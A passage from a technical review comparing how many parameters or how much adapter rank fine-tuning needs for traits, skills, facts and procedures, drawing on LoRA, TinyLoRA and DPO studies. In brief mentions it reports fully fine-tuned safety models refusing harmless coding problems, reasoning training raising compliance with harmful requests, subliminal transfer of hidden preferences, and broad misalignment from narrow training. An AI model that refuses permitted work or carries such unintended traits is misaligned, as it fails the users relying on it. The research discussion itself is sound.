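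| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 |

Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the average gain from training every weight, and training 196 gave 87%. Smaller models needed more parameters. In the 3-billion-parameter version, 16 parameters gave 29% of the full gain and 252 gave 80%. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

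*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor et al., 2026) reran TinyLoRA on ten models from four families, then replaced RL with a search that uses no information from inside the model. The search tries a setting of the coefficients, counts how many problems the model solves, fits a smooth surface to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting. With four coefficients or fewer, it matched or beat RL. This may not mean much for Llama, if RL improved it little. But when the search optimized the accuracy of each model's most likely answer, it passed RL's final accuracy after 2,000 answers, on average over the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while RL used 101,000. Each answer was marked right or wrong, so the search needed at most 2,000 bits of feedback to do this.

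These results count against the weak hypothesis that shifting a disposition takes fewer parameters than a comparable gain in capability. Solving competition mathematics is clearly a capability, and if a large improvement in it takes 13 parameters, or four, there is little room for a shift in disposition to take fewer.

### Why reinforcement learning needs less capacity

Someone who trained a trait with RL and a skill with SFT, or the reverse, could mistake the gap between the two methods for a difference in dimension between the trait and the skill.

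Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to what each method makes the model learn. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce an example solution token by token. Nothing marks which parts matter, so writing "thus" where the example has "so" is penalized as much as a comparable error in the arithmetic. In RL, most of the information in the model's own answers is irrelevant to the task, and the useful information is in the rewards. Features unrelated to correctness appear about equally often in good and bad answers, so their effects cancel over many samples, while the effects of useful features add up.

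A reward that can only be 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information. In the GSM8K runs, the model gave four answers to each of 7,500 problems on each of three passes through the data, so the rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits. If each problem instead came with a worked solution of 100 tokens, and each token carried one bit of information for the model, the solutions would contain 750,000 bits, most of them about wording.

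This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the RL models trained on their own solutions while the SFT models trained on solutions they hadn't written. Morris and colleagues note that SFT might behave differently on a model's own outputs. If SFT on the model's own correct answers also worked with 13 parameters, the source of the text would explain the gap better than the sparseness of the reward. A small amount of information also doesn't guarantee a small update, since one bit is enough to choose between two networks that differ in every weight.

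*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* suggests that SFT does not inherently need many examples or trainable parameters. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct on only 29 reasoning traces from another model recovered much of the available reasoning performance, and a rank-one LoRA also worked at that size. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. For RL, the review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work in which LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning even at minimal rank. The explanation it reports is also that RL updates need little capacity.

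### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the thirteen parameters didn't teach the model any mathematics. Morris and colleagues themselves suggest that the knowledge may already have been in the weights, so training only had to change the style of the answers, for example by making them longer.

The update certainly can't be a store of memorized answers. Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each have 2²⁰⁸ possible settings. For any one setting fixed in advance, the chance that its accuracy on *n* random problems overstates its true accuracy by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). Adding this up over all the settings and allowing a 5% chance of failure gives

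ε = √((208 ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

For *n* = 7,500, ε is about 0.10. So whatever parameter values training ends up with, accuracy on new problems of the same kind is probably no more than ten points below accuracy on the training problems. For an adapter of 3 million parameters, the formula gives an ε of 47, which guarantees nothing because accuracy can't fall by more than 1. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA for this reason, to keep a more refined kind of bound small enough to be informative.

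It is harder to establish whether the model already had the skill, but several results suggest that this makes a large difference. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. *Bits That Count* finds that when a capability is latent, a few bits from a single training example can elicit a large share of the model's best performance, and that teaching a new capability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information.

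Interventions provide the best evidence because they change whether the model has the background for a task while keeping the task the same. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* describes training a model on related tasks before measuring how it learns the target task. After this training, learning the target task looked like elicitation, whereas before it had looked like teaching. The training also shifted the point at which small adapters fall behind full fine-tuning by more than a factor of ten.

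New facts require far more parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimate in *Physics of Language Models* that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the list of 1,000 telephone extensions from the previous section would need about 5,000 parameters. The estimate is for whole models, and adapters may store more or less per parameter, but a 26-byte adapter could not hold the list.

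The reply is probably right about TinyLoRA, but it doesn't support the hypothesis in its original form, because it implies that latent skills take as few trainable parameters to bring out as latent traits. Dispositions would need fewer parameters than skills only if pretraining had supplied more of the traits that developers want than of the skills.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis, measured in bits

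The superficial alignment hypothesis treats fine-tuning in general as elicitation. As Vergara-Browne and colleagues recount, Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. Zhou's group had turned a pretrained model into a good instruction follower with 1,000 examples. Critics replied that models keep improving on many tasks long after the first thousand examples. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* adds a similar reservation, that a few thousand examples can raise chat benchmark scores a good deal, but the gains don't always carry over to harder capabilities.

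The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace both terms with a measure of task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. C(T, δ) is the complexity of reaching a score δ on a task *T* without any model, and C(T, δ | θ) is the complexity when the program can use a model's weights θ. The difference, C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that for many tasks C(T, δ) is large and C(T, δ | θ) is small. Nobody can measure C(T, δ) well, because that would require finding the shortest program that does algebra, for example, without a model.

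Among the programs they built to bound the second term, those containing prompts scored best at the shortest lengths, those containing training examples at middle lengths, and those containing adapters at the longest lengths. Program length therefore puts prompts, examples and parameters on one scale, though it is rather coarse for the shortest programs. TinyLoRA's 13 parameters take up 208 bits, and the code that loads them would take up more than that.

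The earlier figures from this study, a few thousand bits for large gains in mathematics and translation, were for pretrained models. When Olmo3-7B had random weights, no program scored above 1.1% on mathematics or 26.6% on instruction following, compared with best scores of just under 70% on both after pretraining. Post-training raised the best scores further, but its main effect was to shorten the programs needed to reach them. The pretrained model needed millions of bits to reach its top scores, while post-trained models gained hardly anything more from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Some of this reduction in length may be an artifact, because the models' post-training data included the training sets of both benchmarks.

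The model that needed only 13 parameters with TinyLoRA was already instruction-tuned, so earlier post-training had made much of the change before those parameters were trained. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has extra pretraining on mathematics but no instruction tuning, got only 29% of the full gain from 196 parameters and 70% from 392.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues come closest to comparing a skill with something like a disposition. In Olmo3-7B, as the previous section reported, instruction following took five times as many bits as mathematics to reach its best score. In the smaller SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, the order was reversed, and mathematics took over a thousand times as many bits as instruction following. Its mathematics score stopped rising only at about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, which is about the size of the whole model. For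 instruction following, all the models reached their best scores with programs only slightly longer than 10 million bits. One plausible explanation is that SmolLM3 had learned less of the relevant mathematics in pretraining and had to learn it afterward. The point where a score stops rising can also depend on the last point or two of accuracy, so I would not read much into the exact ratio.

### One skill, many dimensions

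A skill has no fixed dimension, even within a single model. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on the same GSM8K problems with the solutions written in 14 styles. Some solutions gave only the answer, some reasoned in a sentence or two, some at length, and some were short computer programs that the researchers then ran. For each style, they trained LoRA adapters of many sizes and recorded the smallest that reached 63% accuracy on the training problems.

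With bare answers, this took an adapter of about 5.2 billion parameters, the largest in the sweep. With brief reasoning it took 3.9 million, and with executable programs 1.5 million. Intermediate steps can make the task easier to learn, even though they lengthen the text, by breaking one difficult jump from question to answer into several easy ones. The steps have to be relevant, though, since inserting eight irrelevant ones into the brief solutions raised the requirement to about 2 billion parameters. Replacing half of the brief solutions with wrong ones raised it to 2.7 billion, presumably because the model could no longer fit the data with one consistent rule.

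The styles with lower dimension also gave better accuracy on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93, or 0.75 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3. Reasoning doesn't always help, however. On a group of puzzles that included rotating colored cubes and counting rectangles, answers without reasoning had the lowest dimension (0.4 million) and the best accuracy.

These counts are far above 13 because the training was supervised, started from a pretrained model without instruction tuning, and used ordinary LoRA, which can't go below rank one. The comparison within the study is more informative. The number of parameters one model needed for grade-school mathematics varied by a factor of about 3,500 depending on how the training solutions were written. A researcher could therefore make mathematics look high-dimensional by training on bare answers, or low-dimensional by training on programs. The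 same is probably true of traits. Honesty might take far fewer parameters to learn from examples that explain why an answer is honest than from examples without explanations, but Prasad and colleagues tested only reasoning tasks.

### A trait and a skill on one scale

Testing the hypothesis requires training a disposition, such as refusing or flattering, and a skill, such as algebra, in the same language model, by the same method and to the same threshold, and then comparing how many trainable parameters each needs. No study appears to have done this. Vergara-Browne and colleagues come close, but the instruction following they study is only partly a disposition. *Bits That Count* applies one measure to arithmetic, science questions and instruction following, but it compares latent capabilities with absent ones.

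A few studies have measured traits alone. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the vector that represents it, so that putting the word in a prompt produces short answers or explanations suitable for a child. The vector has 4,096 numbers because that is the model's width, so this is only an upper bound on how many parameters the style needs, and it might need far fewer.

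The closest match to TinyLoRA's scale comes from robotics. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (Tcheng and Zhu, 2026) used TinyLoRA to train a robot-control model, built around a 7-billion-parameter language model, to carry objects higher while still completing its tasks. Carrying height is a good example of a disposition because the robot can put a bowl on a plate whether it carries the bowl high or low. On the two training tasks, training 8 parameters with evolutionary search raised the bowl by about 5 millimeters, training 64 raised it by about 76 millimeters, and training 256 raised it by 120 millimeters or more. Adding the word "high" to the instruction barely changed the height.

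So substantially changing a simple physical habit took dozens to hundreds of parameters, no fewer than the mathematics took. The two can't be compared directly, because carrying height has no equivalent of a perfect score and the models are different. But the result for the habit doesn't support the idea that dispositions take fewer parameters to change than capabilities.

Changing the robot's style also damaged its skills. The 256-parameter update from evolutionary search reduced success on eight tasks outside the training set from 96% to 24%. An RL update of the same size raised the carrying height by 65 millimeters and reduced success to 54%. Scaling that update down to 60% of its strength kept about half of the extra height and brought success back to 93%. At equal success on the other tasks, larger adapters generally raised the carrying height more. Changing a trait without side effects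 can therefore take more parameters than just changing it, and a count that ignores side effects will make the trait look lower-dimensional than it is.

The same problem would arise for refusal. A model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate, and training one parameter may be enough to produce that. A fair count would require scoring the model on both refusing the right requests and answering the rest, just as a mathematics benchmark scores it on giving the right answer to each problem. It would also require measuring the share of the gain that each adapter recovers. If the threshold is instead a share of the final score, the model may already meet it before training, which makes the dimension zero. The count would also need to use the same training method for refusal and mathematics, either RL or SFT.

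## What rank of adapter traits, skills and facts need

Most studies that vary an adapter's size vary its rank. Rank is a much coarser measure than parameter count, since even a rank-one adapter on a large model has millions of parameters, while TinyLoRA has 13. But rank is useful here because researchers have varied it for traits, skills and new information, which nobody has yet done with parameter counts.

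### Refusal at rank one

Training a model to reason at length often makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Developers can fix this by fine-tuning the model on refusals, but that tends to lower its reasoning scores, an effect researchers call the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried to avoid the tax by limiting the rank of the fine-tuning update. They fine-tuned three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals. For each model, they compared training every weight with training only rank-one additions to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

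The rank-one and fully fine-tuned models became about equally safe, but only full fine-tuning did much damage to reasoning. The rank-one models stayed close to the originals in mathematics, science and coding, with slight drops in a few cases. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tried higher ranks on the largest model, rank one gave the best balance between safety and mathematics, and nearly the best between safety and science. Adapting one of the three feed-forward matrices in only 16 of the 48 layers often worked about as well on mathematics and science as adapting it in every layer.

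So a rank-one adapter can teach these models to refuse. It is less clear that the higher rank of full fine-tuning caused the damage to reasoning. Both methods used the same learning rate (the size of each training step), but other work found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A rate that is moderate for an adapter could have been too high for full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also mention that the fully fine-tuned models often refused coding problems unless the test started the answer for them, and their tests did not. So part of the drop in coding scores came from models refusing harmless requests, which is little evidence of whether they could write the programs.

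### Why surplus rank can damage a skill

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a simplified model in which each task is a linear map from inputs to outputs. The network starts with a map *B* that performs the base skill perfectly, and fine-tuning should add a map *F* for the new behavior. The two tasks use perpendicular sets of input directions. An adapter of rank *r* can then split its update into a part *X* that acts on the new task's inputs and a part *Y* that acts on all the others, and the ranks of the two parts can add up to at most *r*. The error on the fine-tuning data is

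s²‖X − F‖² + σ²‖B + Y‖²

where *s* is the strength of the new task's signal, σ is the strength of the noise in its data, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared singular values.

The second term causes the harm. Fine-tuning inputs contain a little noise along the directions that the base skill uses. The skill responds to this noise, and every such response is an error on the new task. Training can reduce the error by erasing the skill.

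Because the noise is weak, an adapter with little rank to spare gains most by learning the new behavior first. Once *X* equals *F*, any rank left over goes into *Y*, where the most useful thing it can do is cancel the largest directions of *B*, one for each surplus rank. No direction holds more of the skill's total squared size than the largest one does, and the largest one's share is one divided by the skill's stable rank. So

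harm to the base skill ≤ C × (surplus rank) / (stable rank of the skill)

apart from a negligible remainder, where *C* is the error of a model that has lost the skill altogether. Suppose refusal needs rank one and the adapter has rank four. If the skill's stable rank is 100, the three surplus ranks can cost at most 3% of *C*, but if it is 6, they can cost half. Full fine-tuning has no limit on rank and eventually erases the whole skill.

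The result describes training that has run to completion. In full fine-tuning, the erasure is slower than the learning of the new task by a factor of (s/σ)². If the noise is a hundredth as strong as the signal, the erasure is 10,000 times slower, and a run of five passes through the data might end long before the erasure does any harm. The formula is also not specific to traits, and would apply equally to a simple new skill taught to a model with a complex old one.

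Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the prediction that LoRA protects a skill less well if the skill has few dimensions. They taught refusal to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model tuned for instruction following, and measured how its scores on reading comprehension and simple inference changed. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. They suggest that instruction following has fewer dimensions than reasoning, but they didn't measure the dimension of either. The model was also a fifth to a tenth the size of the others, which could explain the result by itself. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no consistent order between the dimensions of instruction following and mathematics, so there is no general reason to think instruction following is simpler.

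### Reasoning at rank one

Rank-one adapters can capture most of the improvement that full fine-tuning brings on reasoning benchmarks. The hypothesis would be stronger if rank one were enough for traits but not for skills. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, once with every weight trainable and once with a rank-one adapter on every matrix. On the mathematics competition AIME 2024, the score rose from 23% to 60% with full fine-tuning and to 50% with the adapter. On a graduate-level science test, it rose from 49.0% to 59.1% with full fine-tuning and to 58.1% with the adapter. Across three benchmarks, the adapter recovered 73 to 90% of the improvement. The 73% figure, from AIME, is the least certain because the test has only 30 problems, and the adapter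 gained eight of them where full fine-tuning gained eleven.

This adapter is more complex than "rank one" suggests. It modifies 448 matrices, so it computes 448 separate numbers for each token, and each number controls a push in its own direction. Ward and colleagues decomposed these numbers into roughly 2,000 distinct features, many for mathematical operators or for words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". Steering along the adapter's directions was inconclusive. Pushes had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times their normal size, and the model then mostly backtracked. A skill can evidently have rank one in every matrix without having a single steering direction.

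A rank-one adapter can also hold a lot of information. This one has just under 10 million parameters, which could store nearly 20 million bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits each. The training set has about 10 million tokens, and fine-tuning data typically carries about one bit per token, so the adapter could in principle store every solution in full. A rank-one adapter must also have room for the refusals, which were short and formulaic. Success at rank one therefore shows only that the training examples can be fit with that much capacity, not that the behavior is simple in any absolute sense.

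*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman at Thinking Machines, is mainly about this relationship between data and rank. The experiments compared ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, searching for the best learning rate for each. In supervised training, the higher ranks learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks kept up at first and then fell behind, the lowest ranks soonest. The pattern was similar for an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset, so the number of examples mattered more than the subject. If instruction following counts as even partly a disposition, this is evidence against a difference in rank between dispositions and skills, although the experiments measured how well each model predicted the text, not how it behaved.

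In RL, rank-one adapters matched full fine-tuning when Thinking Machines trained a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. It chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves performance on mathematics. The explanation is again that rewards carry little information. In one of these runs they carried at most 320,000 bits, roughly a tenth of the number of parameters in the adapter.

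Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Tina* for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. RL with adapters of rank 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 raised its average score on six benchmarks from 41.2% to between 47.0% and 48.9%, with no steady trend across ranks. They suggest that the adapter mostly learns the format of a good solution and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, since accuracy peaked around the time that measures of format, such as answer length, became unstable. This evidence is circumstantial, but the explanation is plausible because the model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's solutions, and RL could draw on that ability.

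Rank-one adapters can achieve most of a reasoning gain, but not always all of it, and higher ranks can still help with skills in supervised training. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that, when the learning rate and scaling suited the rank, high-rank adapters outperformed rank 8 on grade-school mathematics and on programming, where the gain was 3.3 percentage points.

### One fact, a thousand facts

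Facts might seem to be the clearest case of something high-dimensional, yet a single fact needs no more rank than refusal does. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analyze a one-layer transformer and prove that changing one fact takes a rank-one update. If the prompt produces an activation *k*, and the output should change from *y* to *y'*, the update is

ΔW = (y' − y)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

The row vector picks out the prompt and the column vector changes the answer.

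Learning many facts can take a higher-rank update than learning one trait. Suppose an update has to change the output for 1,000 prompts whose activations are linearly independent. The minimum rank is the number of linearly independent changes among the outputs. If the model should now refuse every prompt, the outputs can all change in the same way, and rank one is enough. If the prompts ask for 1,000 different telephone numbers, each output has to change differently, and the update may need a rank as high as 1,000.

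Real networks spread an update over many matrices with nonlinear steps between them, so the exact numbers don't apply to them. But the example shows that rank measures how many different changes an update makes, not how complicated the rule for when to make them is. A rank-one update would also be enough to make the model refuse an arbitrary list of 1,000 requests, although its row vector would have to encode the whole list.

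Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, tested how well adapters memorize new facts. They trained adapters for two models with about 8 billion parameters on invented telephone directories and on false statements such as "Paris is in Italy", using ranks from 2 to 1,024 and between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens of facts. At each rank, recall dropped sharply once the list of facts passed a certain length, which was shorter for lower ranks. Adapters of higher rank memorized more facts, but the gains diminished as rank increased, and the number of facts stored per parameter was highest at around rank 4.

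These limits are too low to be limits on storage. A token from Llama's vocabulary can carry at most 17 bits, so 20,000 tokens hold at most 340,000 bits. A rank-two adapter on the Llama model has about 6 million parameters. At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 12 million bits, or 35 times as much. But that figure assumes very long training, and Back and colleagues trained every adapter for 1,500 steps of eight examples, so each entry in a longer directory got fewer repetitions.

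Another of their experiments suggests the same conclusion. They divided a directory of 64,000 tokens among eight rank-four adapters and always used the right adapter for each question. This worked much better than one rank-32 adapter with the same total number of parameters, but the eight adapters, at 1,500 steps each, also had eight times as much training in total. Higher rank seems to help at least partly by speeding up the learning of many unrelated facts.

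Storing facts also doesn't guarantee that a model can use them together. Chen and colleagues trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where the spouses live. With the two adapters combined, models correctly answered fewer than 10% of questions about where a person's spouse lives, even when prompted to reason step by step.

### Procedures

A procedure combines new information with a skill. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained models to handle customers according to a flowchart. The flowcharts for travel booking and Zoom technical support had 14 steps each, while the one for insurance claims, the hardest task, had 55 steps and 2,381 possible paths. The models never saw the flowcharts and had to infer them from a few thousand sample conversations written by Claude. Claude also played the customer in the tests and scored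 the results from 1 to 5.

Full fine-tuning scored 4.11 for carrying out the travel booking task correctly, while adapters of rank 16, 32, 64 and 128 scored 2.50, 2.54, 2.44 and 2.10. The adapters nearly always ended the conversation, but often by skipping a decision or leaving out needed information. The gap was larger for insurance claims (2.10 at rank 128, against 4.47 for full fine-tuning) and small for Zoom support (4.14 against 4.50).

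The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. The travel adapters reached 51 to 62% of the full fine-tuning score when Claude scored the conversations, and 72 to 85% when GPT-4.1 scored the same ones. GPT-4.1 mostly checked whether the model had gone through the steps, while Claude also penalized invented or contradictory details. Neither range is comparable with the 73 to 90% for reasoning, which is a share of the improvement. That share can't be calculated for the travel adapters because Dennis and colleagues give no score for the models before training.

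They argue that the adapters failed because the task needs high-rank changes. In their analysis, the best possible rank-128 approximation of the weight changes from full fine-tuning captured only 43 to 51% of the total, measured by squared size. But the behavior may not have needed the rest. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments, full fine-tuning on refusals also spread its changes over dozens of directions in most layers, yet a rank-one adapter produced the same level of safety.

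### When scores fall as rank rises

The travel scores got worse above rank 32. Dennis and colleagues take this as a further sign that low-rank updates are unsuited to procedures, but if the task needed more dimensions, scores would rise with rank, as they did slightly for insurance and Zoom. A rank-128 adapter can represent everything a rank-32 adapter can, because training could leave the other 96 directions at zero. The fall must therefore come from the training, which either failed to find a good solution or fitted accidental details of the examples.

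The learning rate is one possible cause. LoRA usually multiplies its update by α/r, where α is a constant and r is the rank, and this keeps the best learning rate roughly the same at every rank. Dennis and colleagues set α to 2r, which makes the multiplier 2 at every rank, and used a learning rate of 0.0002 throughout. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that when the multiplier doesn't change with rank, quadrupling the rank roughly halves the best learning rate.

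*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) used the same scaling as Dennis and colleagues and searched for the best learning rate at each rank. With Adam, the standard optimizer, the best rate on mathematics data fell from 0.0005 at rank 16 to 0.0001 at rank 128. If the travel data behaved similarly, the steps were too small at the lowest rank and too large at the highest. But on programming data the best rate stayed above 0.0002 at all four ranks, so a poor learning rate is plausible but far from certain.

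Dennis and colleagues reply that the rank-32 adapter had clearly finished learning, since it predicted new conversations better than the fully fine-tuned model, with a lower loss (0.81 against 0.89). This rules out too little training, but it also weakens their own explanation. In the Thinking Machines experiments, an adapter that ran out of capacity had a higher loss than the full model. The rank-32 adapter's loss was lower, so it had enough rank for the task it was trained on, predicting the next token. The difficulty lay in getting from good predictions to good conduct over a whole conversation.

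Overfitting may explain more. The adapter's loss on new conversations was lowest after three passes through the data and then rose, while training ran for 20. Dennis and colleagues chose the fully fine-tuned model's checkpoint with the lowest loss on new data, but they don't describe doing this for the adapters. If they tested the adapters after the last pass, the adapters had been overfitting for most of their training, and those with higher ranks can overfit more.

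Tuning does not always prevent performance from falling at higher ranks, however. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) trained classifiers on data with some wrong labels, which higher-rank adapters learned along with the right ones. Choosing the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the stopping point separately for each rank reduced the resulting rise in test loss from 0.53 to 0.16. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a milder case: a model's planning with software tools improved from rank 8 to rank 32 and got slightly worse at rank 64.

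In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference, such as a liking for cats, by training on another model's outputs that never mention it. At one shared learning rate, the preference transferred best at middle ranks. When *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred it most strongly, and transfer declined steadily as rank increased. Broad misalignment after narrow training also fell as rank increased in one 32-billion-parameter model, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), though only at a single learning rate. In both cases the trait was a side effect of the training. The pattern may arise because an adapter with few directions can't fit the examples one by one, so it shifts the model's general character instead.

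### Old behavior and new information

| Study | Target | Rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Refusal | 1 | As safe as full fine-tuning, with most reasoning intact |
| Ward and colleagues | Reasoning, by SFT | 1 | 73–90% of the full gain |
| Thinking Machines | Mathematics, by RL | 1 | Matches full fine-tuning |
| Wang and colleagues | Reasoning, by RL | 4–64 | All within two points |
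| Back and colleagues | New facts | 2–1,024 | Recall rises with rank |
| Dennis and colleagues | New procedures | 16–128 | 51–62% of the full travel score (Claude) or 72–85% (GPT-4.1) |

These results fit better with a division between eliciting what a model can already do and adding what it lacks than with one between traits and skills. Reasoning is a capability, yet rank one was enough for it, as it was for refusal. The models that learned to reason at rank one had already seen a lot of mathematics, and those that learned to refuse may have been relearning refusals that reasoning training had weakened. An invented telephone directory or a particular company's flowchart would be new to any model, so training had to add that information.

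The division is less clean than it looks in the table. The studies differ in model size, amount of data and whether they used RL or SFT, and the low-rank adapters that did poorly on facts might have learned them with longer training. More importantly, the table has no example of a new trait, since the refusal that Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught is a familiar response to a familiar kind of request.

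The insurance procedure may come close to being a disposition. The 8-billion-parameter model could presumably ask for a document, offer a settlement or pass the customer to a colleague at any point in the conversation. It had to learn when to do each, which concerns how it behaves when it could behave otherwise. If that counts as a disposition, then low-rank adapters did worst on a disposition, and it differed from refusal in how much new information it contained.

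## What full fine-tuning leaves in the weights

Low-rank adapters show how low the rank of a weight change can be while still being sufficient. Another approach is to let training change every weight and then measure the rank of the change. If dispositions are low-dimensional, alignment training might produce a low-rank change even without a constraint on rank.

Whether full fine-tuning makes a low-rank change to the weights depends heavily on how one measures rank. Suppose the change W' − W has one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1. Counting the nonzero singular values gives a rank of 101. But the stable rank is (10² + 100 × 1²) / 10² = 2, because the largest singular value accounts for half of the sum of squares. Both numbers are correct, so a researcher who reported only one could call the same change diffuse or concentrated, depending on which they chose.

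### Five measures and a random matrix

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares five measures of rank on real weight changes and on random matrices of the same shape. In the table, σᵢ is a singular value, pᵢ is its share of the sum of squared singular values (σᵢ² / Σσⱼ²), and qᵢ is its share of the sum of singular values (σᵢ / Σσⱼ). The last two columns give percentages of the maximum possible rank, averaged over the matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The weight changes in the table come from SFT on 10,000 instructions with answers.

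| Measure | Definition | Example above | SFT update | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 101 | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) | 89 | 81.6% | 92.8% |
| 90% rank | Fewest directions holding 90% of the squared size | 81 | 54.1% | 71.6% |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 4 | 38.1% | 75.4% |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ | 2 | 9.7% | 43.6% |

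The random matrix is necessary because even pure noise falls well short of the maximum on some measures. In an *n* × *n* matrix of independent random entries with variance 1, the squared singular values add up to about *n*² and the largest is about 4*n*, so the stable rank is about *n*/4. (The average in the table is higher because many of the model's matrices aren't square.) Noise has 4.5 times the stable rank of the SFT update, but the update's threshold count is only 2% below that of noise. Altaf's first impression from the threshold count was that fine-tuning looks almost like noise.

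The measures disagree because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. The strongest direction accounts for 4.2% of the update's squared size, compared with 0.6% in a random matrix, but the weak directions together still account for most of it. Earlier researchers counted directions and described RL and preference-tuning updates as nearly full rank, at over 99% of the maximum. Altaf doesn't dispute the counts, but a random matrix scores about the same.

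For a matrix whose maximum rank is 896, a stable rank of 9.7% of the maximum is about 87, so the weight update from full fine-tuning on instructions is not low-rank in the sense that a rank-one adapter is.

### Is the shape specific to alignment?

A concentrated update would support the hypothesis only if training on something other than a disposition produced a less concentrated one. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on Wikipedia articles, on Python code, and on the same Wikipedia articles with each article's words shuffled. Each run used the same number of training tokens as the instruction run.

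On Qwen, the stable ranks for instructions, Wikipedia and code were 9.7%, 9.3% and 9.4% of the maximum, and the differences were within the margin of error. On SmolLM2 they differed more, at 2.5%, 2.0% and 3.4%, but the instruction run was in the middle. The scrambled articles gave the most concentrated updates on both models, at 4.2% on Qwen and 0.9% on SmolLM2. Altaf doesn't know why, but scrambled text teaches little beyond how often each word occurs, so a concentrated update doesn't show that a model has learned a coherent trait.

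The control for preference training was stricter. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 pairs, then again with the labels swapped in a random half of them, which leaves no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favored the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is chance. Yet the two updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank (5.3% and 5.5%), so learning preferences explains little of their shape.

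The direction of the update did depend on the labels. The update from a second DPO run with real labels, on mostly different pairs, had a cosine similarity of 0.084 with the first run's update and 0.001 with the half-swapped run's. A cosine of 0.084 is far above chance for vectors with hundreds of millions of entries. Some of this agreement may come from the 16% of pairs that the two real-label runs shared, since the effect of those pairs would cancel out in the half-swapped run. Still, the result suggests that what a model learns is reflected in the direction its weights move, which rank doesn't measure.

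These runs were small. The models had 0.36 and 0.5 billion parameters, and each run used about two million tokens per pass. Altaf tried DPO on only one model, and it taught the preferences with modest success. To see whether the pattern holds at larger scale, Altaf also measured thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. The threshold count was 91 to 99% of the maximum for every pair, while stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise.

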